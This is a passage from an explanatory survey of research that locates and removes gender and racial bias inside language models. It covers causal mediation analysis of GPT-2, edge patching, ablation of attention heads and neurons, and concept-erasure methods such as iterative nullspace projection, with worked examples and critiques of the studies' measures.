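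A model without gender bias can still have a total effect above zero. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "nurse" (y = 1), but "he" was 13.1 times as likely as "she" after "man" (y = 13.1), the total effect would be 12.1. Across the 17 templates, Vig and colleagues report that "he" was on average 21.9 times as likely as "she" after "man", and "she" 17.2 times as likely as "he" after "woman". A model with those ratios and no stereotypes would therefore score roughly 16 to 21 on the profession prompts. GPT-2's averages of 97 to 225 are far above that. The random network's near-zero score is little evidence about stereotypes, because any network that has learned nothing about the word "man" would score near zero.

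For GPT-2 small, the article also reports an average of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones. These labels are probably reversed. The overall average of 112.3 is possible only if more than 80% of the prompts come from the high-scoring group, but the list contains 122 stereotypically male professions and only 26 female ones, excluding words like "actress" that are gendered by definition. If the labels are reversed, GPT-2 small had strong stereotypes about male professions and on average none about female ones, although "nurse" was clearly an exception.

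Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because they absorb more of it from the training data. On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size, with or without the filter. On the profession prompts, GPT-2 shows no steady trend, and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had smaller total effects than the base versions (1.8 versus 3.7 for BERT, and 1.8 versus 29.6 for RoBERTa). Better comprehension could also explain the Winobias trend. A model that cannot infer that an injured farmer is likely to scream will give similar answers for "she" and "he", whichever gender it associates with nurses.

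The total effects partly match people's beliefs about gender in each profession. The correlation between the logarithm of the total effect and crowdsourced gender ratings was 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model, so the ratings account for at most about a fifth of the variation between professions. For Winobias and Winogender, the correlation with the occupations' gender statistics was lower, at 0.17 to 0.26.

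### How sparse the bias is

Testing every possible group of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take far too long, so Vig and colleagues built a group greedily, adding at each step the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of replacing the attention weights in all 144. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. In four sizes of GPT-2, the share of heads needed was between 6% and 8% on Winobias and 4% or 5% on Winogender. In a network with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a small group of heads.

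This is good evidence that a few heads matter much more than the rest. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, though, so the ten heads match a net total in which some contributions cancel out.

The three heads with the largest effects also seem to have different roles. In the nurse sentence, one attends to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and a third to the other candidate. Vig had already linked the first of these heads to coreference, working out whom a pronoun refers to, in earlier work that did not involve mediation analysis. These heads may therefore carry gender bias because they interpret pronouns, which the model has to do anyway. Disabling them could reduce the bias but also impair the model's ability to interpret pronouns.

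Changing 4% of the neurons has the same effect as changing all of them. Of that 4%, 57% are in the embedding layer, which holds the model's initial vector for each word, or the first layer after it. The small percentage is less surprising given how the model is built. GPT-2 small has 768 neurons for each word in the embedding layer and in each of its 12 later layers, 9,984 in total. Overwriting all 768 embedding values of "nurse" with those of "man" is the same as changing the word, because the rest of the network is computed from them. The embedding layer, with 7.7% of the neurons, is therefore certain to produce the whole effect in any model of this design and for any property, and the experiment reduced the share needed from 7.7% to 4%.

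The concentration of effects in early layers also has a structural cause. The researchers replaced neurons only at the profession word, but the model predicts the pronoun from the vector at the last word. Once attention heads have copied the relevant information from "nurse" to "that", changing the vector at "nurse" no longer affects the prediction, and in the final layer it cannot. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the method to GPT-2 models after debiasing and further training, and again found the effects concentrated in the first two layers. To find where the information is at each stage, researchers also have to patch the later words. *PatchLens* (2026) describes sweeping across layers and positions as normal research practice.

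The results varied across other architectures. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which Vig and colleagues also used to predict the next words, had a similar concentration of effects in a few heads. BERT and its relatives fill in blanks instead, so there is no single correct way to score a continuation of several words, and the researchers tried six. BERT-large's total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and its effects looked sparse under one method but not under another. None of the five additional models in the neuron experiments showed GPT-2's sharp drop after the embedding layer, and Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

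### Synergy or multiplication

If components act synergistically, replacing them together should have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone. For attention heads, the two figures differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so Vig and colleagues describe the heads as mostly independent and complementary, which is close to the opposite of synergistic. Their claim that gender bias is synergistic depends on the neurons, where the difference is very large.

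| | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate neuron effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect of all neurons | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |
| Natural logarithm of (1 + joint effect) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Much of this gap probably comes from measuring bias as a ratio. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding a fixed amount to the score for "he" multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by a fixed factor. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, with no interaction between them in the scores, their separate effects would add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5, but their joint effect would be 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. The neurons would appear strongly synergistic even though each shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the others do.

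The last row of the table uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The joint effect is 19 to 78 times the sum of the separate effects on the original scale, but only 0.7 to 2.2 times the sum on the logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, because the published figures are averages over prompts and because changing an early neuron also alters later ones, so the sum counts some influences more than once. Still, it leaves little evidence that the neurons amplify one another.

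The same reasoning explains why the heads look independent. Their effects are so small that adding and multiplying them give nearly the same result. For example, if two components each raise a ratio by 5%, multiplying their effects gives a 10.25% increase, while adding them gives 10%.

### Whether the total splits into direct and indirect effects

The third claim is that the total effect roughly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models but not in general. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while withholding aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment cures the patient. The difference between the total and the sum of the two effects is an interaction:

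interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect

In the invented neuron example, the interaction is 92.6 − 89 − 1 = 2.6.

The claim is true by definition when the researchers replace all the neurons, because this is equivalent to changing the word, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. The real test is with attention heads, where a head's indirect effect should be the same whether the rest of the model processes "she" or "he" if there is no interaction. Vig and colleagues fitted a line relating the two versions across all heads and Winobias examples, and found a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two therefore agree well on average, but about a fifth of the variation remains unexplained. Replacing all the heads together gave an indirect effect larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled one, which suggests that attention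 carries most of the bias on this task.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the sum works here. They prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in everything that bypasses it × greatest curvature of the later computation

Changing "she" to "he" alters the sentence very little, so the first two factors are small. This explanation applies to a particular pair of sentences, and a larger change could produce a larger interaction in the same model.

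Interactions also make the result depend on the direction of the replacement. Suppose two components can each make the model output "he" on their own. Inserting either one's value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run has an effect, but the reverse replacement has none because the other component still produces "he". Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads in both directions on a gender-bias task from the 2020 study, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.603, compared with 0.996 on a task that changes one word from singular to plural. Some of the disagreement may involve heads with effects close to zero, whose order small interactions can easily change. Still, a list of the heads most responsible for gender bias should specify which sentence supplied the values and which one received them.

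### What changes when "nurse" becomes "man"

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that activation patching finds the components that process whatever differs between two prompts. "Nurse" differs from "man" in more than gender, because it also names an occupation and suggests a hospital. Any component that responds to those differences and shifts the pronoun will count as a mediator of gender bias. So will a component that connects "man" with "he", though that link is ordinary knowledge of English. Comparing "nurse" with "doctor" would at least keep an occupation in both sentences. The attention experiments have less of this problem because they change only the pronoun.

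The same difficulty affects a principle that Vig and colleagues took from fairness research, that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. They regard "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" as similar individuals and any difference in the model's predictions as unfairness. But a model should respond differently to these prompts, because "man" specifies the person's gender and "nurse" does not.

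The ratio y also exaggerates changes in small probabilities. If GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 1% after "nurse" instead of 3.1%, a difference of about two percentage points, the total effect would rise from about 93 to about 293. A few prompts with improbable pronouns can therefore dominate an average. Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three other measures and found broadly the same patterns, but the effect sizes changed considerably. The total effect on filtered Winobias sentences grew about ninefold from the distilled model to GPT-2 XL with the original ratio, but only 1.3-fold with total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from one continuation to the other. The effects were also less sparse in absolute terms under the alternative measures, though some components still stood out.

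The experiments use only English sentences and treat gender as binary. To partly address the binary treatment, the researchers replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effects were smaller and spread over all the layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that GPT-2 has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. They acknowledge that the test does not isolate the singular pronoun, because "they" could also refer to several people, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

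In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), one reviewer also pointed out that the templates test little more than associations with single nouns, although verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may carry gender associations too. This limits how far the findings extend to ordinary text. Another reviewer argued that mediation analysis assumes no hidden common causes, and that connections that skip layers might violate this assumption. That objection is weaker for a network than for a clinical trial, since researchers can see every value and set the mediator themselves. Skip connections still matter for interpreting the results because they are one way information can bypass a component and interact with it later.

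A third reviewer asked whether the findings could help build a less biased model. Vig and colleagues suggest using mediation analysis to decide where to intervene, but they did not test whether permanently changing the ten heads would reduce stereotyped answers, or how this would affect the model's handling of pronouns.

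## Later searches for the components that carry bias

Vig and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggested that developers might find the few components behind a bias and repair them. Later researchers searched larger models for biases involving nationality, race and group loyalty as well as gender. Many of them describe the biases they found as localised, which can mean three things. Concentration means that a few components account for most of the bias. Recurrence means that the same components account for it after a change of wording, training or model. Separability means that developers can disable those components without harming the model's other abilities. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, ten attention heads might produce all the bias in one sentence template and ten different heads in another, and all twenty might also help the model work out whom a pronoun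 refers to.

### Retraining only the selected heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tested whether permanently changing selected heads reduces gender bias in GPT-2 small. They searched for the heads with causal mediation analysis, with an automated method that tests connections between components, and with their own method, which learns which heads to replace. Five of the top ten heads were the same in all three searches. Most of the heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. This is probably because different tasks involve different "gender-bias heads" in the same model. Chintam and colleagues used short profession prompts, and the 2020 head experiments used longer sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

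They then retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs more and less stereotypical sentences, the share of pairs in which the model favored the more stereotypical sentence fell from 58% to 55% in the best case. Retraining ten random heads did not help. On WinoBias, retraining the selected heads made little difference, and retraining all the attention in the last four layers worked better. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 17% whether the retrained heads were selected or random, compared with 44% when the whole model was retrained.

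### Scoring the connections between components

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and the version of Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters. They scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input, instead of whole heads. This allows a finer search, because a head might send information about gender to one later component and information about grammar to another. By their count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama-2 has about 1.6 million.

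For nationality, they used the prompt "Afghan people are so" and the same prompt with "As expected," in front, with 224 nationalities. For gender, they used "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", with 320 professions. Each prompt had a corrupted copy with "Emirati" or "broadcaster" in place of the original term, because the models showed little bias about either. An edge's score is the change in a bias measure L when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted copy:

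score = |L(original prompt, with the edge's value from the corrupted copy) − L(original prompt)|

This is activation patching applied to a connection. Running it separately for 1.6 million edges would take too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates every score from two forward runs and one backward run:

score ≈ |(corrupted value − original value) · gradient of L|

The gradient is the rate at which L changes with the edge's value. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant, so it can miss effects that appear only after a large change in that value.

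The choice of L matters more than the approximation. For L, Chandna and colleagues added up the probabilities of whichever of the ten most likely next words fell in one category, such as positive words or male words. This total doesn't compare one nationality with another, so a model that praised every nationality equally would score high. A model too damaged to produce an adjective would score zero.

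### How few components are enough

Chandna and colleagues had to remove the highest-scoring 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large, to cut their bias measure, L, by 90%. In GPT-2 small, that is about 13,000 edges, although they conclude that a few edges encode the bias. Replacing the values of just the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small (1.2%) reduced the measured bias by 20% to 36%, depending on the prompt.

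Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, applied the same technique to a more general bias, the tendency to write more positively about "us" than about "them". They combined 165 identities with four templates to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and made versions with "they" for comparison. Their measure was the probability of happy words minus the probability of unhappy words, using a list of words that people had rated for happiness. They tested both sizes of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. When continuing the prompts for 30 word pieces, all four models also wrote happier text after "we" than after "they".

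They report that removing the top 5% of edges lowers the attribution score, which they used to rank the edges, by at least 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-3. When they patched those edges and measured the bias itself, it fell by only 5.7% in GPT-2 small and 35.5% in Llama-3. They also kept the top 30 edges and removed all the others. Judging by the published scores, those 30 edges reproduced between 14% and 39% of the bias score, depending on the model and the prompt. That is a large share for so few edges, but most of the behaviour still came from the rest of the network.

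A search based on probes can make bias look more concentrated than it is. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained probes on the outputs of attention heads to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences. The probes were 73% accurate in GPT-2 small and 80% accurate in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza disabled the most important neurons in the models themselves, the share of sentence pairs in which the models preferred the stereotype barely changed, falling from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. One reason may be that the information reaches the output by other routes. In GPT-2 small, a probe on the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was already 73% accurate.

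### Whether the same components recur

In all three of their models, Chandna and colleagues found little or no overlap between the top edges for nationality and those for gender. The two gender prompts shared many top edges, but adding "As expected," to the nationality prompt produced a largely different set. The researchers suggest that the models represent gender more consistently than nationality. A simpler explanation is that the two gender prompts have the same structure and differ in only two words.

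The bias also changed with the wording. In GPT-2 small, positive continuations outweighed negative ones for 92 nationalities with the short prompt and for 141 when "As expected," was added. In GPT-2 large, the number fell from 139 to 69. The two extra words reversed the tone for at least 49 nationalities in the small model and 70 in the large one, so there is little reason to expect the same edges to be responsible under both prompts.

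Further training also changed the list of top edges, even when the training text was Shakespeare, unrelated to nationality. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after training. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its top edges for "we" prompts and Llama-2 kept 2%. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98%, so the top edges can stay nearly the same even when training targets the bias.

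Some of these changes may come from the scoring method rather than the model. After the same bias-reducing training, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts but 84% of those for "we" and "they" prompts combined. A real reorganisation seems unlikely to replace one list completely and leave the other mostly intact. Prama and colleagues show that their overlaps are generally far above those of randomly chosen edges, which share less than 1%. Comparing two runs of the same model on different halves of the prompts would be more useful, because it would show how much the ranking varies without any change to the model.

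The components a search finds can depend on how its score is defined. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, re-examined a published method for finding bias heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method asks a model to choose between two groups ("Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?") and counts the answer as unfair if the model picks one and fair if it declines. It then selects heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. The original description left part of the formula open, so Alam tried two reasonable interpretations. In Qwen, the resulting selections shared only two of ten heads.

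Alam also tested what the score measures. A ranking of Qwen's heads based only on answer length had a correlation of −0.95 with the ranking based on fairness, so the score seemed to track length. Alam then put the same questions to the model in four prompt styles, one of which asked for a single short sentence. Among those short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score. Across all four styles, the choice of prompt explained 64%. A set of heads found with one prompt style may therefore reflect that style as much as any bias.

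### Race and ethnicity in three models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for neurons linked to race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers are Chinese, French and American. They used machine-written toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from clinical notes. Some notes stated the patient's race directly, and others only hinted at it through a language or country of origin. The search had three steps:

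1. Train a linear probe to predict the group from the model's final-layer representation, which gives a direction for each group.
2. Rank the neurons in the last four feedforward layers by how closely the vector each one adds to the representation matches that direction.
3. Take the top 20, check which words each neuron makes more likely, and keep those whose words clearly fit the group.

Hu and colleagues found neurons that covered different aspects of race and ethnicity. In Llama, one promoted "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing", and another promoted Chinese surnames. All three models had neurons for Native Americans that promoted colonial vocabulary. Direct mentions of race led to neurons for group names, while indirect mentions led to neurons for places such as Haiti or Russia. Hu and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread across many units. Their evidence is stronger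 for the variety of these neurons than for their number, because they searched only four layers and never measured how many neurons a prediction depends on.

They then asked each model to guess a patient's race from the indirect hints. The models made different mistakes:

| Model | Total errors | Most common error | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | White patient classified as Asian | 27 |
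| Mistral-7B | 21 | White patient classified as Black | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 413 | White patient classified as Asian | 395 |

To correct these errors, they multiplied the selected neurons' positive activations by −5 and their negative ones by 5, so that every neuron suppressed the words it usually promotes. With the neurons from direct mentions, this eliminated the wrong label in all three models and raised the share of correct answers on the misclassified notes to 100% in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. The neurons from indirect mentions had less effect. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

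This is limited evidence about what caused the errors. The selected neurons make words like "Asian" more likely, so reversing them suppresses those words, whatever led the model to choose them. In Llama, the neurons identified from direct mentions of Asian patients had an average activation of −0.59 on the notes about White patients that the model labelled Asian. On average, they were already making the wrong answer less likely, and the intervention strengthened that effect. The published results also cover only misclassified notes, so they don't show whether the models would still recognise Asian patients correctly.

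Gender may be easier to locate than race. According to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), replacing the feedforward activations of a single layer consistently changes a patient's gender in generated clinical text. Race involves several words and a range of early and middle layers, and the same kind of intervention changes it only partly. Success with gender is therefore weak evidence that a similar repair would work for race.

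### What else removal damages

Chandna and colleagues replaced the values of the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They then measured the models' bias and their performance on two other tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding names in text. The table shows the changes in bias and in performance on the grammar task.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small: bias | Grammar | GPT-2 large: bias | Grammar | Llama-2: bias | Grammar |
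|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | +8.9% | −3.1% | −9.2% | −2.1% |
| Nationality, "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −71.3% | −4.7% | −35.4% | −0.01% |
| Profession, "scolded" | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.9% | −6.4% | −28.8% | −5.7% |
| Profession, "praised" | −19.9% | −2.6% | −1.2% | −10.0% | −25.0% | −7.1% |

The harm to other tasks varied widely. In Llama-2, one intervention reduced the nationality bias by about a third and left both other tasks almost unchanged. In GPT-2 large, the gender interventions harmed grammar more than they reduced bias. Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias shares components with other language skills, but they did not report the effect of replacing the same number of random edges. The replacement values for the grammar task came from copies of the sentences with "XYZ" in place of every noun, so they could harm a model's grammar judgments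 whichever edges were replaced.

Prama and colleagues did include random edges. The table gives their results for 1% of edges, with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Bias, top edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −3.2% | −1.6% | −7.0% | −5.5% |
| GPT-2 large | −14.8% | −5.7% | −23.7% | −29.0% |
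| Llama-2 7B | −26.4% | −6.3% | −64.2% | −65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | −35.6% | −9.9% | −54.0% | −50.4% |

Intervening on the top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as intervening on random ones, so the ranking picks out connections that matter for bias. HellaSwag performance fell by about the same amount in both cases, which means the drop comes mostly from the intervention itself and not from any special link between bias and language ability. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by at least 440 points in every model, leaving the models barely able to predict text. Some of the reduction in bias may reflect this damage.

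Removing part of an attention head's output does much less harm than removing all of it. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, selected 20 heads in each of four small models and compared the two methods. One sets a head's whole output to zero. The other, called ROBIN, compares the head's output for "he" and "she" in up to 400 sentence pairs, finds the four directions in which it differs most, and subtracts only those. Each head's output has 64 dimensions, so most of it remains. The bias gap in the table is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points.

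| Model | Gap, original | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

The two methods chose mostly the same heads, so the difference in perplexity probably comes from how each method changed them. This is the best evidence here that developers can remove something related to gender from a head while keeping most of its other functions.

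It is less clear that the models became fairer. Jahan used the Winobias sentences to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate test that also covers race, religion and profession, the preference for stereotypes rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points in all four models. The gap measure is also flawed because it shrinks if a model gives both pronouns a low probability. The ranking favours heads that affect pronoun predictions in general, whether or not they affect "he" and "she" differently. Without a comparison with random heads, the experiment cannot show that these particular heads carry the bias.

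Alam made that comparison and found no benefit from disabling the selected heads. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76.2% to 77.5% under one interpretation of the formula and to 87.3% under the other. In Llama, it rose from 70.8% to 79.5% under one interpretation. Under the other, it appeared to fall to 58.2%, but 31% of the model's answers had become impossible to classify, so Alam excluded that result. A developer who looked only at the share of unfair answers could have wrongly concluded that the model had become fairer.

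Across random sets of ten heads from the same layers, the share of unfair answers in Qwen ranged from 64.1% to 100%. A study that compares its selected heads with only one random set could therefore find an improvement or a deterioration by chance.

Alam's experiment was smaller than the original, using 60 questions instead of 2,516 to choose the heads, and it used compressed versions of the models. It could still detect an effect, since disabling the opposite heads, those that scored highly on fair answers, turned 21 refusals into a choice between the groups and did not turn any choices into refusals. This suggests that the method finds heads involved in refusing to answer, which is how it defines fairness, rather than heads that hold stereotypes. The prompt, which told Qwen to play a persona, mattered far more than the selected heads. Removing that instruction reduced unfair answers from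 96.7% to 18.0% on a separate set of questions.

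## Iterative nullspace projection: removing gender from representations

Concept erasure changes a model's representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen property, such as gender, from them. Unlike disabling biased heads or neurons, it doesn't require finding the components responsible. One widely used method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), grew out of criticism of an earlier approach that removed a single gender direction from word vectors.

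### One gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec, a set of word vectors trained on Google News articles, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, whose title is an analogy the vectors produced. To find a gender direction, the researchers subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the direction that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences. A single pair would be less reliable because words can have several meanings, as with "man", which can also be a verb or an exclamation.

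Their main method has two steps. The first takes every word that has no gender by definition, such as "nurse", and subtracts the part of its vector w that lies along the gender direction g (a vector of length 1):

new vector = w − (w · g) g

It then rescales the result to length 1. The second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both.

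Crowd-workers in the United States judged 19% of the vectors' top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors moved by less than half a point.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described a less direct bias between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Their method moved "receptionist" down the list of softball-related occupations. They had no independent measure of how much of this similarity should remain, so they could offer only examples.

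### Bias that remains among neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the indirect bias systematically. They took the 500 words whose original vectors leaned most towards "he" and the 500 whose vectors leaned most towards "she", excluding words that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the 1,000 words into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' gender leanings with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gender-leaning words also predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others from their debiased vectors, with 88.9% accuracy. It reached 96.5% on vectors from a rival method, which concentrates gender in one removable coordinate during training.

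Debiasing changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but it hardly changes how close "nurse" is to "receptionist", because it removes a similar amount from both words along the same direction. A résumé classifier that never sees an explicitly gendered word could therefore still learn to prefer stereotypically male vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine that association.

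Some of what survived debiasing may not be bias. The words leaning most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those leaning most towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". Such words would probably cluster by topic even in text without stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg's results for professions are stronger evidence of bias. They counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and compared that number with the profession's own original leaning. The correlation was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

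### Train, project, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, concluded that gender is spread over many directions and that people cannot think of them all. INLP learns the directions from labelled examples:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Project each representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero.
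3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

The goal is linear guardedness, the condition that no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. With two groups, the classifier has a single weight vector w. Once w has been scaled to length 1, the projection is

Px = x − (w · x) w

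Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same subtraction, but here w comes from a trained classifier and the process continues after the first subtraction.

An invented example with four biographies shows why one round may not be enough. Each representation has three numbers, and the third encodes the person's profession.

| Person | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, nurse | (3, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
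| Beth, surgeon | (10, 0, −2) | (6.4, −4.8, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Carl, nurse | (−3, −4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Dan, surgeon | (−10, 0, −2) | (−6.4, 4.8, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |

The linear classifier that separates the women from the men by the widest margin has w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For Beth, w · x = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 6. Subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 4.8, 0) from her representation leaves (6.4, −4.8, −2). After the same projection is applied to everyone, this first classifier gives zero for each person and can no longer separate the women from the men.

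A new classifier can still tell Beth from Dan, but Ann and Carl now have identical representations, so it gets one of them wrong and its accuracy is 75%. Its weight vector is (0.8, −0.6, 0), and Beth's weighted sum is 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (6.4, −4.8, 0) from her representation leaves (0, 0, −2). After this second round, each woman has the same representation as the man in her profession, so no classifier can recover gender. The third number still separates nurses from surgeons.

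Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under standard training conditions, each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so a later round never undoes an earlier one. They also prove that a projection changes the distance between two points by no more than the difference between their positions along the removed direction w, so two words that lean equally towards "he" stay exactly as far apart as before. This result helps explain why the clusters survived when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one direction.

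### Gender in word vectors after 35 rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male-leaning, 7,500 as female-leaning and 7,500 as neutral according to their position along the he–she direction, then ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The overlap between automatically formed clusters and the gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%. On this measure, INLP did far better than the methods Gonen and Goldberg had criticised.

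Directions learned from data also worked better than directions chosen by hand. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten rounds of INLP, but still 80.7% accurate after the ten differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" were removed. The comparison may favor INLP somewhat, because a three-class classifier can supply more than one direction per round.

The vectors stayed useful after INLP. On one test of word similarity, their correlation with human judgments rose from 0.373 to 0.489, a gain that Ravfogel and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. First names changed more than other words. For example, the nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson".

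However, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so an auditor who tried only that type would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone. Much of the bias among neighbours also remained, as the correlation between a profession's original gender leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

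INLP has the same weakness on current language models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied it to representations from 13 models to erase three properties, one of which was the gender of the person in a short biography. Afterwards, a newly trained nonlinear probe was still about 14 percentage points more accurate than a constant guess, averaged over all the models and properties. The paper's own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and adjusts each representation to make the probe less accurate, while keeping the representation close to those that real text produces. The strongest version reduced the probe to chance on gender in 12 of the 13 models and lowered accuracy in predicting professions by at most five points. The test used only one probe design, and a different one might still detect gender.

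### Short biographies and the true-positive-rate gap

Because word vectors make no decisions about people, Ravfogel and colleagues used a dataset from fairness research to test whether erasure makes a classifier fairer. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Bias in Bios* by searching an archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier has to predict each person's occupation from their biography with the first sentence removed. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) puts the share of men in the dataset at 53.7%.

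The gender labels come from the pronouns in each text, so there are only two, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. The task is also simpler than hiring, although recruiters do read such texts to work out what someone does. The task's main advantage is that every person's correct occupation is known, so researchers can compute the gender gap in true-positive rate for each occupation.

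A classifier that looked only at which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a more male profession than the real one. Across occupations, the classifier did better on women relative to men where the share of women was higher, with a correlation of 0.85.

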